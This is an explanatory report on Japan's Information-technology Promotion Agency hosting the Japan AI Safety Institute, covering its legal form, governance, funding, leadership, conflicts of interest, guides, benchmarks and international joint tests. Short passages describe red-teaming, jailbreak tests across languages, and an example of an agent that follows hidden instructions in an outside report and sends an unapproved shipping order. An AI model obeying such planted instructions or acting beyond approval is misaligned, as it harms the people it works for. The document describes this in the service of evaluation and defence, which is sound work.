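# Japan's Information-technology Promotion Agency as host of the Japan AI Safety Institute

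## What IPA is and what it means to house the institute

The Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA, 情報処理推進機構) is a Japanese public agency that carries out government policy on computing. Its best-known work is in cybersecurity, national examinations for IT workers and standards for digital skills. Since February 2024 IPA has also housed the secretariat of the Japan AI Safety Institute (J-AISI), through which the government studies how to test AI systems and what harm they could cause. The United States and Britain had set up similar institutes in late 2023. J-AISI has no regulatory role, as its deputy director, Kenji Hiramoto, told a seminar on AI rules in Japan and abroad (平本, 2024, *AIと規制について*).

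According to its brochure, IPA began on 1 October 1970 as an association to build up a domestic software industry. It took its present legal form in 2004. It is an incorporated administrative agency, a public body with its own legal personality and management, so it can sign contracts, employ people and keep accounts in its own name. The responsible ministers set its targets and assess its results. *Data related activities in AISI and IPA* (Hiramoto, 2025) reports that IPA has more than 600 specialists. IPA runs a team that helps organisations under targeted cyberattack, keeps a public database of software vulnerabilities, and trains gifted young programmers. Its IT examinations drew 770,720 applicants in fiscal 2025, the year to March 2026.

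### How ministers direct the agency

Ministers set IPA's targets for a five-year cycle, and IPA writes a plan for meeting them. Each year the ministers grade the results S, A, B, C or D, with S the highest. A B means the agency met its targets, and an A means it exceeded them. The current cycle runs from April 2023 to March 2028.

The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) has long overseen IPA. In April 2025 the Digital Agency, which runs the government's own digital reforms, began to share that oversight. A change in the law had given IPA the job of writing data standards for government systems and made the prime minister, as head of the Digital Agency, a second responsible minister, but only for tasks related to that job.

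J-AISI entered the five-year targets at the same moment, more than thirteen months after its launch. In the revised text, METI and Digital Agency's *独立行政法人情報処理推進機構 第五期中期目標* (2023), the ministers ask IPA for four things:

- to set up and run J-AISI;
- to study AI safety evaluation and draw up possible standards for it;
- to work out how such evaluations should be done in practice;
- to coordinate rules with counterpart bodies abroad, which includes comparing Japan's framework with theirs.

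The ministers rate this work as highly important and highly difficult, but set no numerical target for it. They will judge it by how much it has contributed to AI safety in Japan. Other parts of IPA have targets of 130 start-ups, patents and business deals by former trainees, or 300,000 visits a year to a training website.

The annual ratings are even less informative about J-AISI, because it gets no grade of its own. It is part of a block of work on digital infrastructure that also includes data-sharing systems, the training of young programmers, help for companies going digital and, recently, semiconductor finance. For the whole block, IPA reports spending of 4.43 billion yen and a staff of 136 in fiscal 2025.

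For fiscal 2024, both the block and IPA overall received an A. The official rating, METI and the Digital Agency's *独立行政法人 情報処理推進機構の令和６年度における業務の実績に関する評価*, credits IPA's careful preparation for its new role in supporting chipmakers. J-AISI appears further down, on a sheet where IPA assesses its own work. IPA gives itself high marks there for publishing two guides within about half a year of the institute's launch and for giving about 100 talks "amid a staff shortage". The minister added no grade to that sheet.

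The pattern repeats a year later. In its *独立行政法人情報処理推進機構の令和７年度における業務の実績に関する評価* (2026), a self-assessment from June 2026, IPA gives the block an S, citing a new technical concept for data sharing, a public-private council on data, and an investment in the chipmaker Rapidus. The ministers' column was still blank, and their marks can differ from IPA's. For fiscal 2024 they lowered IPA's A for digital skills to a B and raised its A for cybersecurity to an S. Neither the block's earlier A nor its provisional S is much evidence about how well J-AISI works.

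### The launch of February 2024

On 21 December 2023, at the seventh meeting of the government's AI Strategy Council, Prime Minister Fumio Kishida gave the instruction that led to J-AISI. On 14 February 2024, METI, IPA and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates AI policy across ministries, jointly announced the institute's opening, with Akiko Murakami as director.

METI's announcement, *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), listed three provisional tasks for J-AISI: researching criteria and standards for evaluating AI safety, examining how to carry out such evaluations, and working with its counterparts abroad, above all the American and British institutes.

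Accounts of who took part differ a little. METI's notice named nine ministries and offices and four public institutes. A year later, Japan AISI's English-language *National Status Report on AI Safety in Japan 2024* (2025) listed ten ministries and five institutes as founders. The later list has one more ministry because it counts two units of the Cabinet Secretariat separately. It has one more institute because it includes RIKEN, a large national research institute that was missing from the launch notice but had joined by that summer.

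The current count is twelve ministries and offices, according to Japan AISI's July 2026 overview, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）について* (2026). The ministries for health, agriculture and transport are new, but the total rose by only two because the Cabinet Secretariat is now counted once. The five institutes are IPA itself, AIST for industrial technology, NICT for communications, NII for informatics, and RIKEN.

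### What "housing" means in law

IPA houses J-AISI's secretariat, the office and staff that do the daily work. J-AISI as a whole is the wider arrangement among the twelve ministries and five institutes. Both J-AISI and Hiramoto describe it as a "virtual organization".

J-AISI almost certainly has no legal personality of its own. The ministers' account of its origins mentions a prime minister's instruction and a government decision to place J-AISI in IPA, but no statute that creates a new body. In the rating forms, the legal basis for the block that contains J-AISI is the article of IPA's statute that lists IPA's tasks. IPA's *独立行政法人 情報処理推進機構 第五期中期計画* (2023), its plan for meeting the ministers' targets, includes setting up and running J-AISI in IPA's work. The brochure lists J-AISI's guides among IPA's products, under the heading "AI Trust Framed by IPA".

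In August 2024 J-AISI concluded a partnership agreement with the five institutes, including its own host, IPA. This does not imply that J-AISI is a legal person, because the agreement is a framework for cooperation, and a body can take part in one without being a legal person. The partners do joint research and surveys, give J-AISI advice and information, and register their own AI safety projects with it so that J-AISI can present them together.

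### Who decides what

Decisions about J-AISI fall to three different bodies.

A liaison conference of the ministries and institutes is responsible for government policy on AI safety. The Cabinet Office's science and technology secretariat runs the conference, which meets at the level of bureau chiefs, senior officials just below the top of a ministry. METI and the Digital Agency say the conference handles policy because AI can affect so many areas of government that no single ministry's agenda covers it.

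J-AISI's own projects go to a steering committee chaired by the J-AISI director. Its members are division heads from the ministries and representatives of the five partner institutes. The committee discusses important matters in running J-AISI, and J-AISI reports its plans and results to the ministries. The ministries and partner institutes also supply people, who may sit on the committee, hold a second post at J-AISI or join it on secondment.

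IPA handles everything that requires a legal person. It receives the money, signs the contracts, hires staff and accounts for the result. After the government decided in December 2025 to strengthen J-AISI, IPA began asking ministries for staff in mid-February 2026 and prepared to advertise fixed-term posts. The IPA chair has final responsibility within the agency. Matano (俣野, 2026), the IPA executive in charge of management planning, explains in the presentation *新しい政策実装ニーズに応える公共機関の経営改革* that the executive officers IPA introduced in July 2025 can act quickly in their own fields, but only under the chair's final responsibility.

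This puts IPA in a slightly odd position, because its ministers grade it on running an institute whose direction comes from a conference that IPA does not control and in which METI is one ministry among twelve. In a 2025 report, Japan AISI acknowledged the drawback of this design, calling governance in Japan "multi-layered and difficult to be flexible and agile", partly because the agencies involved have different information-management rules and computer systems. The report contrasts Japan, where the ministries issue directives and Japan AISI does the studies, with Britain, which put its institute inside a ministry so that one organisation decides on both policy and technology.

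### One project, from the Cabinet Office to the contractors

METI's plan for a funded project from January 2026, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の抜本的機能強化の推進* (2026), aims to fundamentally strengthen J-AISI. METI writes that J-AISI has been short of staff and budget since its founding, and that its AI safety and security capabilities are inadequate as a result. The stated purpose is to raise private investment in AI by giving companies systems they can trust.

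The first half of the project concerns AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Contractors survey the security problems that arise when several agents work together. The findings form the basis for a guide for developers and users, and a tool for checking systems against the guide. METI suggests healthcare and robotics as possible fields to cover, along with material common to all industries.

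The second half is about benchmarks, standard sets of test questions for measuring an AI model. The contractors write two similar sets of questions and answers, one for training a model and one for testing it, and a program to run the evaluation. Possible subjects include bias, false information, data leaks, law, medicine and "jailbreaks", prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules. Another part of the work is a study of certification schemes in Japan and abroad, with a view to building one for AI safety.

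The money takes four steps:

1. The Cabinet Office holds the funds, which come from a supplementary budget for fiscal 2025, under a programme for turning research into practical use.
2. It transfers them to METI.
3. METI passes them to IPA as part of its operating grant, the money a ministry pays an incorporated administrative agency to do its work.
4. IPA, acting for J-AISI, hires private companies.

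The payments go through METI and IPA. The liaison conference and the steering committee have no part in them, though they can shape what J-AISI does.

The targets are one guide, one tool, three published datasets, one evaluation program and the design of a certification scheme based on the survey. The schedule ends in March 2027. IPA is the contracting party, and METI's organisation chart makes two J-AISI deputy directors, Hiramoto and Nishimura, responsible for delivery on IPA's side, with program directors and an official named Watanabe above them. The numerical targets count only finished products and don't measure whether companies use them.

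A year earlier, the same Cabinet Office programme had also funded METI's *AI安全性確保に関する調査・分析・普及展開事業* (2025), a project to research AI safety and spread the findings. METI's *AIロボティクス分野等の安全性に係る事業実証・研究開発事業* (2026), on the safety of AI in robotics, ran alongside the January 2026 project and was also meant to strengthen J-AISI. All three drew on supplementary budgets, which the government passes during the year in addition to the regular one. At least part of J-AISI's work has therefore depended on money that ministries must apply for each time.

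### What else IPA has taken on since 2024

J-AISI was the first of a run of new duties for its host.

| Date | New task for IPA |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Housing J-AISI's secretariat |
| July 2024 | Certifying operators of platforms on which companies share data |
| April 2025 | Writing data standards for government and related sectors, with the Digital Agency |
| May 2025 | A security labelling scheme for IT products, and work on national cyber defence |
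| August 2025 | Investment, debt guarantees and other finance for semiconductors and AI |

The cyber-defence work follows from two 2025 laws, which allow the prime minister to commission IPA to analyse the cyberattack reports that critical infrastructure operators must file and to handle information about software vulnerabilities.

Finance is the sharpest break with IPA's past, at least in scale. Under another 2025 law, the agency can buy shares in companies that prepare to make next-generation chips, lend to them on terms that put IPA behind other creditors, guarantee their debts and subsidise their interest payments. The law also provides for support to companies that install large numbers of servers, since the government argues that generative AI needs far more computing power than Japan has. In February 2026, IPA invested 100 billion yen in Rapidus, a company set up to mass-produce advanced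 chips in Japan, and became its largest shareholder. Thirty-two companies also invested a combined 167.6 billion yen.

An agency that finances the chip industry thus also houses the institute that studies how to evaluate AI. None of the government, IPA or J-AISI documents cited here describes this as a conflict of interest, but that is weak evidence that there is none, since every document comes from a body involved in the arrangement. Matano sees a different danger, that IPA's rapid growth could turn its departments into silos, each with its own budget, staff and information. Matano's remedy is closer coordination from the centre, and the slides do not discuss whether J-AISI needs any separation from the rest of the agency.

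## The people in charge of IPA and the institute

Yutaka Saito, the IPA chair, runs the agency and is responsible for its money and staff. Akiko Murakami directs the institute's programme within the policy that the ministries set. Their English titles can be confusing, because IPA calls its chair "Commissioner" while the institute's English organisation chart lists Murakami as "Executive director" (Japan AI Safety Institute, 2025).

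### The chair and executives of IPA

METI appointed Saito on 1 April 2023 to succeed Tatsuo Tomita. His term ends on 31 March 2028, the last day of IPA's current five-year targets, so one person should be responsible for all five years. According to METI's appointment notice (2023), Saito joined Hitachi in 1979 and rose to executive vice president in charge of its information and telecommunications business. In 2018 he moved to Fanuc, which makes industrial robots, to lead its work on internet-connected machines. He became an adviser to IPA in 2020 and headed its Digital Architecture Design Center before taking over the agency.

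Saito still held the post in late November 2026, when IPA's website carried a greeting from him. Saitou (IPA uses both spellings) lists three commitments in *Message from the Commissioner*: digital foundations for society, training people, and cybersecurity. He does not mention AI safety or J-AISI. His deputies have the English title "Vice Commissioner". Two of them, Ryoji Uchida and Keiichiro Mitani, attended an advisory panel meeting in July 2026 with the chief technology officer, Satoshi Sekiguchi, according to the panel's minutes (IPA, 2026).

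Saito also led a rebranding in which the agency changed its English name to Innovation Platform Agency, Japan, in June 2026. IPA's *Shaping Evolution* explains that most of the agency's work is no longer promoting information technology. The agency kept its Japanese name and its abbreviation.

The executive officers that IPA introduced in July 2025 rank below this top group and count as employees under IPA's pay rules. Matano lists ten areas for them, including AI, digital infrastructure, security and financial support. At the same time, IPA set up a management planning centre to handle strategy, legal risk, personnel and finance for the whole agency. The centre also collects staff ideas for new policies, and these can be included in METI's budget requests.

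It is hard to tell which executive is responsible for J-AISI. Matano's list does not assign the institute to anyone. The officer for AI covers "the use of AI and related work", which might or might not include it. IPA also has a chief AI officer, whose field does include AI safety, but that role is to bring expertise into management decisions, not to run a department. The clearest evidence is that until at least July 2025, J-AISI's secretariat was part of IPA's Digital Infrastructure Center, which would put it under the officer for digital infrastructure. The July 2026 organisation chart places the secretariat simply "within IPA". In IPA's 2026 brochure, the chair writes that society cannot move forward while it is vague who bears responsibility, but the chart leaves this vague for J-AISI.

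### Akiko Murakami

Murakami worked as an AI researcher at IBM Japan's Tokyo research laboratory from 1999, then became responsible for AI products. In 2021 she moved to the insurer Sompo Japan to lead its digital transformation, and a year later she became its chief digital officer. Since April 2025 she has also been group chief data officer of the parent company, Sompo Holdings, with the rank of managing executive officer. J-AISI's July 2026 overview lists both Sompo posts as current, so she directs a government institute while holding senior jobs in the private sector.

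Murakami (村上) became director of J-AISI in February 2024. METI's launch notice of 14 February 2024 names her as director, and her slides from June 2025 give the same month. Her *世界のAI安全性の動きとAIセーフティーインスティテュートについて*, from July 2025, mistakenly gives April 2024.

As of mid-2025, she also held many advisory roles. She was deputy chair of the Cabinet Office's study group on AI regulation and sat on panels for the Digital Agency, the education ministry, the privacy regulator and the Tokyo government. She was on the steering committee of NII, one of J-AISI's partner institutes, and managed projects in an IPA programme for young innovators. She also headed the planning group of the digital economy committee at Keidanren, Japan's main business federation.

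### The deputies and their staff

J-AISI has had a larger and less stable group of deputies than its single director might suggest.

| Date | Deputy directors | Units in the secretariat |
|---|---|---|
| June 2024 | Kenji Hiramoto, Hideyuki Teraoka | Five teams: strategy, technology, frameworks, standards, security |
| December 2025 | Hiramoto, Nishimura (西村卓) | Seven teams, with practical use and international work added |
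| July 2026 | Hiramoto, Nishimura, Satoshi Sekine | Three groups: strategy and planning, evaluation research, safety verification |

Hiramoto is the only deputy who has been there throughout. He advised the government on IT and led data strategy at the Digital Agency before joining IPA to head its Digital Infrastructure Center. *AI Safety Institute (AISI)*, the Japan AI Safety Institute's 2024 introduction, also lists him as secretary general, so he managed both the institute's office and the part of IPA that contained it.

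Nishimura has since taken over as secretary general and runs the office day to day. According to the Japan AI Safety Institute's *AISI採用、出向ガイド* (2025), a guide for job applicants and companies that might lend staff, Nishimura came from the communications ministry via the consulate in Sydney and a Cabinet Office post on medical data. The guide describes the J-AISI post as full-time, whereas Murakami and Hiramoto both combined theirs with another job. This is probably the most important change in the leadership since 2024, because someone senior now works only for the institute.

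Sekine joined the list of deputies between December 2025 and July 2026. The July overview lists no separate area of responsibility for him and does not link any of the deputies to the three new groups. It also lists Asaoka (浅岡孝充) as an investigator for strategy and governance. The group names suggest that the institute is putting more weight on testing, since two of the three refer to evaluation or verification.

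### What Murakami wants the institute to do

Murakami's argument for AI safety starts from Japan's economy. In her June 2025 talk, she pointed out that the population is shrinking and that Japan's labour productivity was the lowest in the G7 in 2023. She argued that AI could help, but that cautious companies hold back because they fear its risks and will use it if someone can assure them it is safe. She calls being too afraid to use AI the biggest AI risk, since companies that avoid it lose competitiveness and innovate more slowly.

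She acknowledges the harm AI can do, citing examples such as a hiring tool that marked down women and ransomware that a man was arrested for making with the help of chatbots. She also distinguishes between two Japanese words that people often use together. *Anzen* means safety, which she defines as freedom from intolerable risk, following an international standard. *Anshin* means peace of mind, which is subjective. She thinks J-AISI has to provide technical means for safety and information for peace of mind.

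The argument is weakest in linking fear to adoption. Murakami cites a survey in which more than 45% of companies already used generative AI at work, though many worried about data leaks and wrong answers. This shows that companies are worried, but not that worry keeps the rest from using AI. A lack of skills or of a clear use for AI could matter as much, and a safety institute can do little about either.

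J-AISI makes a stronger case for a public institute. It argues in the recruitment guide that countries need to share information and make rules together because a company can offer an AI service worldwide almost at once, and that no single company can do this work. Murakami adds that companies need their own safety measures even when they build on someone else's model. In the July 2025 talk, she applied a similar argument to J-AISI, calling joint work with other Japanese research bodies indispensable.

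Her priorities for J-AISI from fiscal 2026 go beyond giving advice. *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート 2026年度以降の活動の方向性について* (村上, 2026) sets out two main tasks. J-AISI should create its own measures of AI safety and should be able to carry out evaluations itself, as Britain's institute does. Until then, its work on evaluation had consisted mainly of comparing Japanese and American guidelines, writing guides and releasing a tool for testing systems built on language models. In a 2024 English presentation, J-AISI said that it "is not an R&D organization".

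She also wants to extend the work to AI agents and to "physical AI", meaning AI that controls robots. One of her examples is a production-planning agent that reads an outside report containing hidden instructions and sends out a shipping order that nobody approved. A test that only checks whether the agent finished its plan would miss this, so evaluators need to look at the intermediate steps. In another example, a care robot has to recognise that an escalator is dangerous for someone in a wheelchair, although it should take a child by the hand and use the same escalator.

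According to Murakami, Britain and the United States build testing skills inside government, while the EU relies on law. Under her plan for Japan, companies and the government would build benchmarks together, and the government would use them for its own evaluations. J-AISI would also give technical help with drafting rules, binding ones included, if the government decided it needed them. By May 2026, Murakami had added two further roles, gathering and analysing information about AI and coordinating with other countries.

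### How neutral is the institute?

At an event for a benchmark project on 21 May 2026, Murakami described J-AISI in her slides as a "public third-party body" that checks AI from an expert and neutral standpoint. The same slide lists her job at Sompo Holdings. J-AISI is public, and it is a third party in the sense that no AI developer owns it. Whether it is neutral depends on who directs and oversees it and who else its staff work for.

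**The director's other job.** Murakami has a conflict of interest because she also works for Sompo, an insurance group, though the conflict is milder than it would be if she worked for a company that develops AI models. In June 2025 she argued that consumers have a right to know whether companies use sound AI to decide insurance payouts, and Sompo makes such decisions. If J-AISI gave advice on how to evaluate those systems, or decided not to address them, Sompo would be directly affected. Her post at Keidanren raises a similar question, because Keidanren represents the companies that the advice is for.

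There is still a good case for appointing someone like Murakami. She has done AI research and has had to get a large company to use the results, and few career officials have done either. She also shares decisions with the ministries and partner institutes that sit with her on the steering committee. A full-time director would remove the conflict, but might lose touch with how companies use AI.

METI, the ministry whose job is to promote industry, has a lot of influence over IPA. It appointed the agency's chair and two auditors, according to a June 2023 notice from METI (2023). One auditor came from the Mizuho financial group, and the other had once run a security laboratory at IPA. Former METI officials also move into IPA's management. An IPA disclosure from October 2025 lists one, Shimizu (清水幹治), who joined METI's predecessor in 1993 and became an IPA director in April 2024. Publishing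 such moves makes them easier to scrutinise, but does not make IPA independent of the ministry.

METI doesn't control J-AISI's policy, because the Cabinet Office convenes the twelve ministries that set it, including the police and the health ministry, which have less reason to put industry first. But the wider government also wants AI to spread. Murakami's May 2026 slides describe J-AISI's purpose as making Japan the easiest country in the world in which to develop and use AI. An institute with that purpose can be neutral between companies' products, but will find it harder to be neutral about whether companies should use a product at all. This seems to limit its neutrality more seriously than Murakami's second job does.

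Companies and public bodies can lend people to J-AISI, who become IPA employees under a contract between IPA and the lender. IPA pays the lending company a salary at IPA's own rates. They normally work full-time, but specialists can come for two or three days a week. In December 2025, 20 of J-AISI's 35 staff were full-time, so Murakami is probably not the only one with a second employer.

The recruitment guide explicitly states what companies get in return for lending staff. Full-time secondees go back to their own company one day a month to report and collect requests. The company can receive the latest information that confidentiality rules allow, and it can suggest what J-AISI should build, though J-AISI decides whether to build it. J-AISI also gives priority to the company's requests for seminar speakers. This is a sensible arrangement for an institute short of specialists, and contact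 with companies helps it write advice they can use. It also gives the companies that lend staff earlier information and easier access than other companies have.

The guide's only explicit rule on conflicts of interest is that a company cannot bid for work that its own secondee handles, though it can bid for J-AISI's other projects. The same limit applies to people who have a second job or work for J-AISI on the side. The guide has no rule for secondees who draft advice that their employer will have to follow or who test a competitor's model, and it does not specify when the director should step aside. IPA's general staff rules presumably cover some of this, since the secretariat's staff are IPA employees.

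Such gaps will matter more if J-AISI goes beyond publishing voluntary advice and, as Murakami plans, tests models itself and helps set up a certification scheme. Companies could then win or lose customers over its results.

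## What the institute has published and what it has tested

J-AISI has published a lot of guidance and done little evaluation of its own. With such guidance, a hospital that wants patients to describe their symptoms to a chatbot can go through a guide point by point and decide for itself whether the chatbot is safe enough, without anyone at J-AISI seeing the system. In an evaluation, an institute gets access to a model and runs its own tests to find out what the model can do, ideally before the public can use it. Britain's institute works this way. In October 2026 the British government confirmed that it would keep early access to the newest American models, according to Japan Today's *UK retains early access to test latest US AI models*.

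### The guides

J-AISI's guides build on a set of voluntary AI guidelines for businesses, which METI and the communications ministry issue. J-AISI and METI jointly run the panel that updates them. J-AISI's annual report of 31 March 2026, AISI Japan's *AI セーフティ年次レポート 2025* (2026), lists these main guides:

| Guide | Version and date | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation perspectives | 1.10, March 2025 | What to check in an AI system |
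| Red teaming | 1.10, March 2025 | Testing a system from an attacker's point of view |
| Known attacks | March 2025 | Attacks on AI systems described in research, and their effects |
| Data quality | 1.01, December 2025 | Keeping data fit for use by AI |
| Incident response | January 2026 | Limiting the damage when an AI system fails |
| Chief AI officer (two documents) | Due March 2026 | Appointing an executive for AI and organising the work |

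Much of J-AISI's later work rests on the guide to evaluation perspectives, which first came out in September 2024. It starts from six broad aims: human-centredness, safety, fairness, privacy, security and transparency. From these it derives ten perspectives:

1. control of harmful output
2. prevention of false information and manipulation
3. fairness and inclusion
4. handling of high-risk and unintended uses
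5. privacy protection
6. security
7. explainability
8. robustness
9. data quality
10. verifiability, meaning that others can check how the system was built and tested

One data quality check is whether the developer keeps proper track of where the data came from, as Murakami explained in her May 2026 slides for the Japan AI Safety Institute. If the hospital's chatbot looks up its answers in a collection of medical leaflets, the hospital would need to know who wrote each leaflet and whether a newer one has replaced it. Someone has to look at these records because a chatbot that accurately quotes an outdated dose could pass a test for harmful language.

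In red teaming, people try to get past a system's protections so that the developer can fix them. J-AISI's guide covers who should do this, when, how to plan it and how to turn the results into improvements. The 2025 revision added a worked example, a trial on a system that searches documents before it answers, with its planning papers and final report. Akinai (春夏冬, 2026) points out in *日韓のAI安全機関が初の合同技術会合 2日間で30人、韓国側はマルチモーダル・レッドチーミングを紹介* that the example involves only text, so attacks through images or sound need separate treatment.

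The incident guide assumes that AI systems will sometimes fail and focuses on detecting failures early. It covers the whole supply chain, which matters when a company's chatbot runs on another company's model. In its English slides on incident response, AISI Japan argues that nobody can fully characterise an AI system in advance, so evaluation has to continue once the system is in use. The same limit applies to Britain's pre-release tests.

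Of the two documents on chief AI officers, one is for the officer and whoever makes the appointment. The other is a manual for the officer's staff and for the legal, personnel and IT departments that have to work with them. A Cabinet Office paper of 7 April 2026 lists the guidebook among J-AISI's existing work, so it seems to have come out roughly on time.

There is little evidence of how many companies use any of this, and the annual report gives no figure. It mentions that a communications ministry panel on AI security used the list of known attacks as reference material, and that more than 30 organisations have joined J-AISI's industry working groups. Organisations that volunteer to work with J-AISI are probably more interested in AI safety than most, so their participation is weak evidence of whether an ordinary hospital or small firm uses the material.

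### The industry working groups

J-AISI set up a working group under its steering committee in March 2025 to test the guides on real uses of AI. The group had four subgroups in its first year. The Mitsubishi Research Institute, a consultancy, ran the secretariat, and specialists, mostly from private companies, held the discussions and ran the tests. The subgroups reported at a meeting on 10 March 2026, and J-AISI's slides from the meeting list their work and planned publications.

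| Subgroup | Leader | Subject of the trial or study | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | Ubie, a health technology company | Language models for medicine | Guide with a check sheet for each stage of development |
| Robotics | AIST | A robot carrying goods in a café, and a remotely operated mobile robot | Guide for developers and suppliers |
| Data quality | IPA | Electronic data from the official gazette | Revised guidebook, checklist and report |
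| Conformity assessment | J-AISI | How to check AI against standards | Report on the open questions |

The healthcare guide is closer to what the hospital needs than the general guide because it applies the ten perspectives at each stage of development. But it covers only software that does not count as a medical device, so it would apply to the symptom chatbot only if regulators do not classify the chatbot as one.

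IPA contributes expertise as well as an office and a legal framework. Its own work is clearest in the data quality subgroup, which it led. The group drew up the checklist and tested how data quality affects an AI system's answers. IPA also publishes a survey on its website, repeated since 2024, on whether suppliers and managers explain AI systems properly to the people who use them.

The conformity subgroup has moved more slowly because it first had to work out what certifying an AI system would involve. J-AISI has done more concrete work on standards outside the group. According to its annual report, it chaired the committees that drafted Japanese versions of two international standards, one on assessing the impact of AI systems and one for bodies that audit companies' AI management. Each committee met six times in the year.

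One lesson from the first year was that the same technology carries different risks depending on the field and the user. This supports writing more guides for single industries. In October 2026 J-AISI added subgroups for education and "geo AI", which works with geographical data, bringing the total to six.

### A tool that does some of the checking

To apply a general guide, a company has to turn it into specific test questions and data, and J-AISI acknowledges in its annual report that this takes expertise and some trial and error. J-AISI therefore released its free, open-source tool for testing systems built on language models in September 2025. NEC and other contractors built the tool, according to the Cabinet Office's April 2026 assessment of the institute.

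The tool sends test questions to a system and scores the answers automatically, for example to see whether the system gives out harmful information. A person has to do other checks, such as whether the developer has written a system card, a document describing the system and its limits.

For the automatic part, J-AISI planned to reuse existing software such as Inspect, a testing program from Britain's institute, and to focus its own effort on test data and checks that follow the Japanese guide. This seems sensible because sending questions to a model works much the same way everywhere, while what counts as a safe answer depends partly on the country.

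About ten companies joined a task force in October 2025 to compare the tool with their business needs. By March 2026 the task force had collected ideas for improving it, and around 100 people attended a public meeting on the work. The tool makes it easier for the hospital to check its chatbot, but the hospital still does this itself and nobody outside has to confirm the result.

### Joint tests with other countries

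J-AISI has come closest to evaluating models as a public body through its work in the ten-member international network of AI safety institutes. In a joint test, several institutes test the same models and compare their methods and results. The Cabinet Office credits Japan with leading the network's joint testing track.

The second exercise, in early 2025, examined whether safety protections work equally well in different languages. Japan led the track, but Singapore's institute led this exercise. The institutes tried more than 6,000 translated prompts on two models whose weights are public, in ten languages including Japanese, Korean, Farsi and Swahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around a model's safety rules. The protections varied by language and type of harm. So did the reliability of using another AI model to grade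 the answers, which is a reason to keep human graders.

A third exercise tested AI agents, and the network published the results in July 2025. A conference talk that May on the joint tests had authors from IPA, the Japan AI Safety Institute, NII, the University of Tokyo and a security company called SherLOCK, so even here J-AISI relied on people from outside its own office.

Translated test questions have a weakness because the topics that need care differ from country to country. NII (2025) has a collection of 1,800 questions and reference answers, all written by hand and including subjects that are especially sensitive in Japan. Developers can use it to train a model to answer safely. In NII's example, an early Japanese model listed methods when asked for cruel ways to kill someone, but refused after training on 244 safety examples. Other members of the network wanted similar data for their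 own regions. NII advises them to write their own, since translations of the Japanese questions would not fit local conditions.

The network has since worked on shared methods. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that the network agreed in February 2026 that an evaluation needs a clear purpose, and that it completed its first guidance on best practice in July. J-AISI also held its first technical workshop with South Korea's institute on 8 and 9 October 2026. Thirty people attended. The two sides discussed testing across languages and cultures, and the Korean side presented its work on red teaming systems that handle more than text. According to Akinai, J-AISI's announcement mentioned no signed agreement or plan for a joint project.

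### JAI-Trust, a benchmark built by volunteers

JAI-Trust is a project to build Japanese benchmarks for the safety and security of generative AI. Satoshi Sekine of NII, also a J-AISI deputy director, leads it. In *JAI-Trust*, Sekine (関根, 2026) traces the project to a symposium at NII in summer 2025, where developers and researchers agreed that they needed shared tests. About 60 people came to the launch meeting that autumn. By 18 May 2026, 122 people were active in its online workspace, nearly all of them volunteers. The budget goes to computing, data and tools.

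The case for a shared benchmark is that a company testing its own model finds it hard to be objective and may not be honest. Sekine also thinks that no single organisation can impose a definition of safety, because the public has to accept it in the end. JAI-Trust therefore has ten subgroups with leaders from different places:

- companies lead the work on bias, harmful conversations, false information, jailbreaks and data leaks;
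- AIST leads on robotics and on models that handle images or sound;
- a public agricultural research body leads on farming;
- a security university and SherLOCK jointly lead on security and agents;
- Kagoshima University leads on the software for running the tests.

This doesn't entirely solve the problem of companies assessing their own work. NTT, which develops language models, leads the subgroup on harmful conversations. A wide membership makes it harder for one company to bias the tests, but developers as a group could still prefer tests that their models are likely to pass.

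J-AISI presented the project's first half-year of work on 21 May 2026 at an event which nearly 500 people attended in person or online. Much of the work was still preparatory. The security and agents subgroup had reviewed foreign benchmarks and sorted English test sets by type of security risk. It had experts correct the Japanese translations, then ran the tests on models in both languages to compare the answers. The subgroup calls this a first step towards writing its own Japanese data. NII's warning about translation applies less here, since an attack on an agent's software is less likely to depend on local culture than a question about a sensitive social issue.

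Inspect, the British testing platform, makes its tests public so that anyone can examine them. In its slides on the planned Japanese platform, J-AISI instead proposes keeping the questions on a central server, to which companies would connect their models. This would prevent developers from training models on the answers and let J-AISI collect the results in one place. J-AISI acknowledges that it would also make it harder for outsiders to see how the scores were produced.

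### How much can J-AISI test by itself?

In an assessment dated 7 April 2026, the Cabinet Office concluded that J-AISI, unlike the institutes of other leading countries, lacked the research capacity to build its own testing tools or carry out evaluations. It said J-AISI merely used the results of its partner institutes, without being able to direct them, and had only recently begun to hire contractors. J-AISI did not test for hidden backdoors, deliberate malfunctions or attempts to steer people's political views. The Cabinet Office said J-AISI had therefore produced only guides for companies and, like METI, blamed a shortage of staff and money.

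Two of its examples concern work that J-AISI published under its own name: a testing tool that NEC and others built, and safety data that NII wrote and J-AISI gave to other countries. The JAI-Trust benchmark project is a similar case. J-AISI's annual report says the institute led it, but according to Sekine, NII paid for most of it in fiscal 2025 and it came under J-AISI's name only in fiscal 2026.

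The annual report supports the central criticism too. A week before the Cabinet Office's assessment, J-AISI still listed Murakami's priority of evaluating AI itself as a future goal. It also wrote that Japan needed to find ways to work with companies on evaluation, as Britain and the United States already did.

"Only guides" is still an exaggeration, because J-AISI had helped to test real models with other institutes and to draft standards, and the tool is more than a guide even if contractors built it. The Cabinet Office was also arguing for a bigger institute, which gave it a reason to stress the weaknesses. Using the partners' work is not necessarily a failure, since J-AISI's job includes connecting existing research. The criticism that J-AISI cannot direct that research is more serious, because a gap such as backdoor testing can stay open if no partner chooses to fill it.

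An agreement with a leading developer could help. On 29 October 2025 J-AISI signed a memorandum of cooperation with Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, on the day its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi. The Cabinet Office's summary lists three main areas:

- sharing information and good practice on evaluating models;
- developing tools and benchmarks for measuring what models can do and what risks they pose;
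- exchanging views on where AI is heading.

None of these commits Anthropic to letting J-AISI test a model before release. The annual report, five months later, mentions the memorandum but no evaluation under it. In April 2026, the Cabinet Office's list of future work still included testing new products from companies with such agreements. J-AISI signed a second memorandum, with OpenAI, on 29 May 2026.

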